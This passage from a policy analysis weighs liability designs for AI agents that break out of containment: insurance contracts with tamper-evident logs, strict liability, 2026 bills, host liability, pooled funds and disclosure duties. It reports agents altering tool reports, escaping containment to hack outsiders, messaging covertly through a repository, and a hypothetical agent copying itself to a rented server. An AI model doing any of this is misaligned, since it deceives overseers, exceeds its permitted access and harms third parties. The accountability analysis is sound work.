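Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have built a system in which a company that runs an agent deposits money in advance and loses some of it if the agent breaks a stated rule. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe how it works:

1. The company writes a promise that a program can check, such as "email only the addresses on this list". It fixes a payout, p, and puts a reserve into a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that pays out under fixed rules.
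2. Software records each action the agent takes through its tools. After each record it sends the user a signed code, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(Tₙ)), where Tₙ is the new record and H turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing an old record would change every later code, so the user could prove that someone had tampered with it.
3. A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and puts down a deposit.
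4. The company has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the codes and runs the check. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives p and gets the deposit back. If it didn't, the company keeps the deposit.

The user also wins if the company sends nothing or sends an altered record. This rule is useful because a claimant normally depends on records that the other side holds. Agents may alter records too. Hua and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's agents changed what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

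They connected the system to two popular agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and settled 16 test claims on a live blockchain. Recording a session cost less than a cent. They then checked how many rule violations the system could find in three sets of agent tests.

| Test | Runs with a broken rule | Found with existing records | Found with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, where attackers try to trick the agent | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested |
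| τ³-bench, airline and shop customer service | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench, office tasks | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| All, counting AgentDojo's existing records in both columns | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The overall figures overstate how well the system works, because AgentDojo supplies 60% of the cases and its attacks often send money or information to a stranger, which a list of approved recipients catches easily. In customer service, the system missed more than four in five bad runs until the agent had to record the customer's consent in a fixed format.

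False alarms would also cost money. With fuller records, the system flagged 22 of 298 runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, but her address appeared only in his instructions, not on the approved list. If the company paid $100 for every false alarm, it would lose an average of $7.38 per run in which the agent did nothing wrong.

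The system is poorly suited to breakouts for now. It pays only users registered for the session, so Oakes could not claim. It also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the recording software or pass work to agents that lack it, but an agent that has broken out might do either. Hua and colleagues also discuss OpenAI's agents, which exchanged messages through a software repository they were allowed to use. A list of approved destinations would not have caught this, but a rule that the agents could only download from the repository might have.

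The reserve is another obstacle, because Larkfield would have to lock up $10 million, five times what it owns, to guarantee Oakes's loss. An ordinary insurer needs much less per customer because most customers have no breakout in a given year. The tamper-evident records, which an ordinary insurer or court could use, are probably more valuable to outsiders than the automatic payment. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes treating such logs as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its task and making developers responsible for keeping them.

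### Strict liability and the bills of 2026

Strict liability would let Oakes recover from Larkfield without proving carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI recommends it for some AI harms. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil also wants the law changed. Courts by themselves are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, as law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

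The case for it is strongest if agents sometimes break out despite reasonable care. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate in that situation. Under negligence, Oakes would bear the whole loss even though Larkfield chose to run the agent.

But strict liability wouldn't make Larkfield more careful. Containment would save it even less than under negligence, because care would no longer free it from liability. A rich tenant that now pays for 30% of its breakouts would buy containment only if making claims easier raised that share above 40%. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also asks whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear every risk of a model they can't assess. One answer is to make the developer liable alongside them.

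Several proposals would do this in some form. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want operators and developers to face criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The tests in the table come from a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, covers an older bill, the AI LEAD Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, has written two model bills for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026).

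| Proposal | Who would pay | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers | The operator knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, or the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known its agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan), a draft | Developers | Easier claims for outsiders |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes the firms that deploy AI | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty or strict liability |
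| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defective model |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, without proof of fault or defect |

The Hawley-Murphy bill would help a victim like Hugging Face the most. It would amend the federal computer crime law, which already covers the cost of responding to an intrusion but generally requires intent. Under the bill, a claimant could instead show that a developer should have known what its agent could do and lacked reasonable safeguards. The bill would help less against an operator like Larkfield that didn't expect its agent to hack anyone. It also faces political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens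 Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules.

The institute's product liability bill would make each company in the chain liable for the full harm its actions helped cause. It would void any contract that makes another company indemnify the developer for such harm, so Larkfield would no longer owe Anthropic an indemnity. Larkfield's indemnity to a host that only rents out machines would probably remain valid, because the bill's definition of a distributor covers companies that host a model for others but does not clearly cover those that only rent out machines.

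Its catastrophe bill would not help Oakes. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill covers property damage only if it reaches $1 billion, a hundred times Oakes's loss. The bill also exempts infrastructure providers.

### A host that pays what its tenant cannot

Under residual liability, the host would pay whatever its tenant owes an outsider but can't afford. None of the proposals above is reported to do this. The AI LEAD Act makes the deployer a similar backup for the developer, since a firm that deployed AI can ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. A host would usually be a much better backup than a small deployer.

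After a $10 million breakout, Larkfield would pay its $2 million and the host would pay the other $8 million. Without precautions, the host expects to pay $160,000 a year. Safer defaults would cost the host $20,000 and halve its expected payments, saving it $80,000 a year. Larkfield's containment would then cut the yearly chance of a breakout from 1% to 0.25%.

| | Yearly saving from containment |
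|---|---|
| Host | $60,000 |
| Larkfield | $15,000 |
| Both together | $75,000 |

Larkfield wouldn't spend $60,000 on containment to save $15,000. But the host could require containment in the lease and take $50,000 off the rent. Larkfield would then spend a net $10,000 to save $15,000, and the host would give up $50,000 to save $60,000. Both firms would be better off, and the expected harm to Oakes would fall from $200,000 a year to $25,000.

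This assumes Larkfield owes damages even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, neither Larkfield nor its host would owe anything if Larkfield was careful. That would give the host even more reason to demand containment, but less reason to improve its own defaults.

Hosts would say it is unfair to make them pay for a customer's mistake, and some might leave the market. Something similar happened in car leasing. New York and a few other states once made leasing companies pay for accidents their customers caused, however careful the company had been. Some carmakers stopped leasing cars in New York in 2003, and Congress largely abolished such rules in 2005. But a host has much more control than a leasing company, which can do little about how a customer drives. The host can restrict an agent's connections and notice when ten machines become two hundred.

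A limit on the host's share could make the rule less drastic. With the limit at $6.5 million, containment would still save the two firms a combined $63,750, slightly more than it costs. But Oakes would bear the remaining $1.5 million, and neither firm would count that part of the harm when deciding how much care to take.

Residual liability also covers cases where nobody can find the tenant. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that controls its own money, copies itself to a rented server and no longer belongs to anyone. Nobody has documented such an agent yet. If one appeared, the host might be the only company Oakes could sue, which would give the host a strong reason to verify its customers' identities.

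### Protection for hosts with safe defaults

A law could excuse hosts from residual liability if they kept approved default settings. The host would almost certainly comply, since it would spend $20,000 to avoid an expected $160,000 in liability. But it would then have no reason to pay for Larkfield's containment, and Larkfield would not buy it alone. Precautions and expected harm would total $120,000 a year, much less than the $200,000 without precautions but more than the $105,000 under full residual liability. Oakes would also lose its claim to the other $8 million.

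The protection should therefore be partial. If safe defaults reduced the host's maximum payment from $8 million to $6.5 million, the two firms would still have a reason to add containment, but they would lose that reason if the maximum fell below $6 million.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explores combining liability with such protections and no-fault compensation. An Illinois bill supported by OpenAI, SB 3444, would protect developers from some claims over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). An accurate report can still describe poor containment, so making the protection conditional on working containment settings would do more for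 outsiders.

Approved settings can also go out of date. Ohio's 2018 data protection law offers a partial solution. It gives companies a defence to some data breach claims if they follow a recognised security framework and keep up with revisions to it.

### Minimum assets and the nuclear model

A law could require every operator to own enough to pay for the harm it might cause. Under strict liability, containment would pay for itself only if Larkfield had at least $4 million at stake, so Larkfield would have to raise money or stop running the agent. Compulsory insurance is less harsh because Larkfield could buy the cover without having that much money itself. The Institute for Law & AI recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, so an agent that only reads files could be exempt.

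Legislators may also set a minimum amount of insurance cover and then fail to update it. American trucking companies that carry ordinary freight between states generally need $750,000 of cover, a figure that has not changed since the 1980s. A minimum for AI agents that was similarly left unchanged would soon fall below the $2 million of cover that containment requires.

For losses too large for one company, the main American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. The owner of each large reactor buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors pay the excess afterward, up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further loss.

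An article in Lawfare proposes a similar pool for the companies that develop the most advanced models, which would jointly pay for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could afford. The pool would be based on the American system in which other insurers help pay the claims of one that fails. The proposal also predicts that the companies would monitor one another, according to a summary in Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The nuclear industry's history gives this prediction some support. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators created an organisation that inspects its members' plants, though they also feared stricter regulation.

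A pool of hosts could make each member less careful. Suppose ten hosts share the $8 million loss equally, so each pays $800,000. Safer defaults would then save a host only $8,000 on its own share, less than the $20,000 they cost. But one host's safer defaults would save the ten together $80,000, so they have a reason to require them of every member. The pool could also make the host whose tenant caused the breakout pay the first $2 million, which would be enough to make the defaults worthwhile for each host even if the other members never checked.

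The limit on liability is harder to defend. Nuclear operators don't pay for damage above the limit in the very worst accidents, so the public carries part of their risk. AI companies would get the same benefit unless the law charged them for it.

### A duty to tell victims

Oakes can't sue over a breakout it never discovers. A law could require any operator, developer or host that learns of a breakout to tell the owner of the affected system within a few days and to keep the records. If this raised the share of breakouts for which a rich tenant pays from 30% to 50%, containment would save that tenant $75,000 a year instead of $45,000, and the tenant would then buy it.

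Current American proposals go only part of the way toward moving the loss. Eastland reports that a federal AI task force told companies in October to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but did not specify the consequences. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the government's standards agency write standards to help companies identify agents on their networks and who is behind them, as Axios reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those standards could help a victim trace an intruder it has noticed.

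A duty to report breakouts can also discourage a company from looking for them. The law could reduce this problem by starting the deadline when the company should have found the breakout, and by punishing companies for missing records. The institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer can't produce them, the court may assume they would have hurt its case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also proposes better safety documentation, drawing on industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

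### What could go wrong

Residual liability would raise prices for small tenants. If the host passed on all its costs, Larkfield would pay $105,000 a year for both precautions and the remaining expected harm, compared with the $40,000 it expects to lose today. Its agent earns $150,000, so Larkfield would keep running it. A tenant whose agent earned $90,000 would switch it off, which is the right result if its risk is the same as Larkfield's. The higher price would be unfair to a tenant whose agent is safer than the host can tell, and that tenant would need a cheap way to prove it, such as certification.

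Hosts with more at stake would want to see more of what their tenants do, but a tenant such as a clinic may have good reasons to keep patients' records from its host. The law could list what a host may require, such as connection limits, machine counts and narrow credentials, and forbid it from demanding the contents of files. This would miss some dangerous agents, but it would preserve much of the benefit, because the precautions in the example are mostly settings.

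Some tenants would move to hosts in countries with weaker rules. The AI LEAD Act addresses a similar problem by requiring foreign developers to name an American representative for lawsuits before they offer a system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. A law on hosts could copy this, but a representative is little use if the host has no assets in the country. Requiring the host to pay a deposit would give Oakes something to collect. Even so, the most careless tenants would be the most likely to leave for a host that ignored the law, and their victims could be worse off than before.

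Developers might also run fewer safety tests, since several of the known breakouts happened during tests. Skipping tests would save money if the liability covered only tests. If it also applied after release, a developer that skipped a test would still have to pay for any harm a dangerous model caused later, and that harm would probably be greater. Sealing and checking a test environment costs little compared with training a model, so the liability should most discourage developers that test carelessly.

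Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a company should pay punitive damages when an accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large to insure. This would address risks that ordinary damages can't, but it might also lead companies to avoid or hide the small accidents that reveal a larger danger. Courts could limit punitive damages to cases where the missing precaution would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

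### Which design addresses which failure

In the table, "capped hosts" means that a host stands to lose too little, and "unpriced risk" means that a careless tenant pays the same fees or premiums as a careful one.

| Design | Too few assets | Undetected harm | Capped hosts | Unpriced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher caps for harm to outsiders | Partly, if the host was at fault | No | Yes, from about $2 million | No |
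| Direct claims by outsiders | No | No | Only if the host makes a promise too | No |
| Refunds tied to precautions | No | No | For computing bills only | For computing bills only |
| Containment duties the host checks | No, but fewer breakouts | Partly | No | Partly |
| Proof of insurance | Yes, up to the cover | No | No | Yes, if premiums reflect care |
| Automatic payment | Up to the reserve, and not yet for outsiders | Partly, through better records | No | No |
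| Strict liability for operators | No | No | No | Partly |
| Residual liability for hosts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the host can check care |
| Protection for safe defaults | No | No | Yes, for the defaults only | No |
| Minimum assets or compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the minimum | No | No | Yes, if premiums reflect care |
| Pooled fund | Yes, up to the fund's limit | No | Partly | Only if contributions reflect care |
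| Duty to tell victims | No | Yes | No | No |
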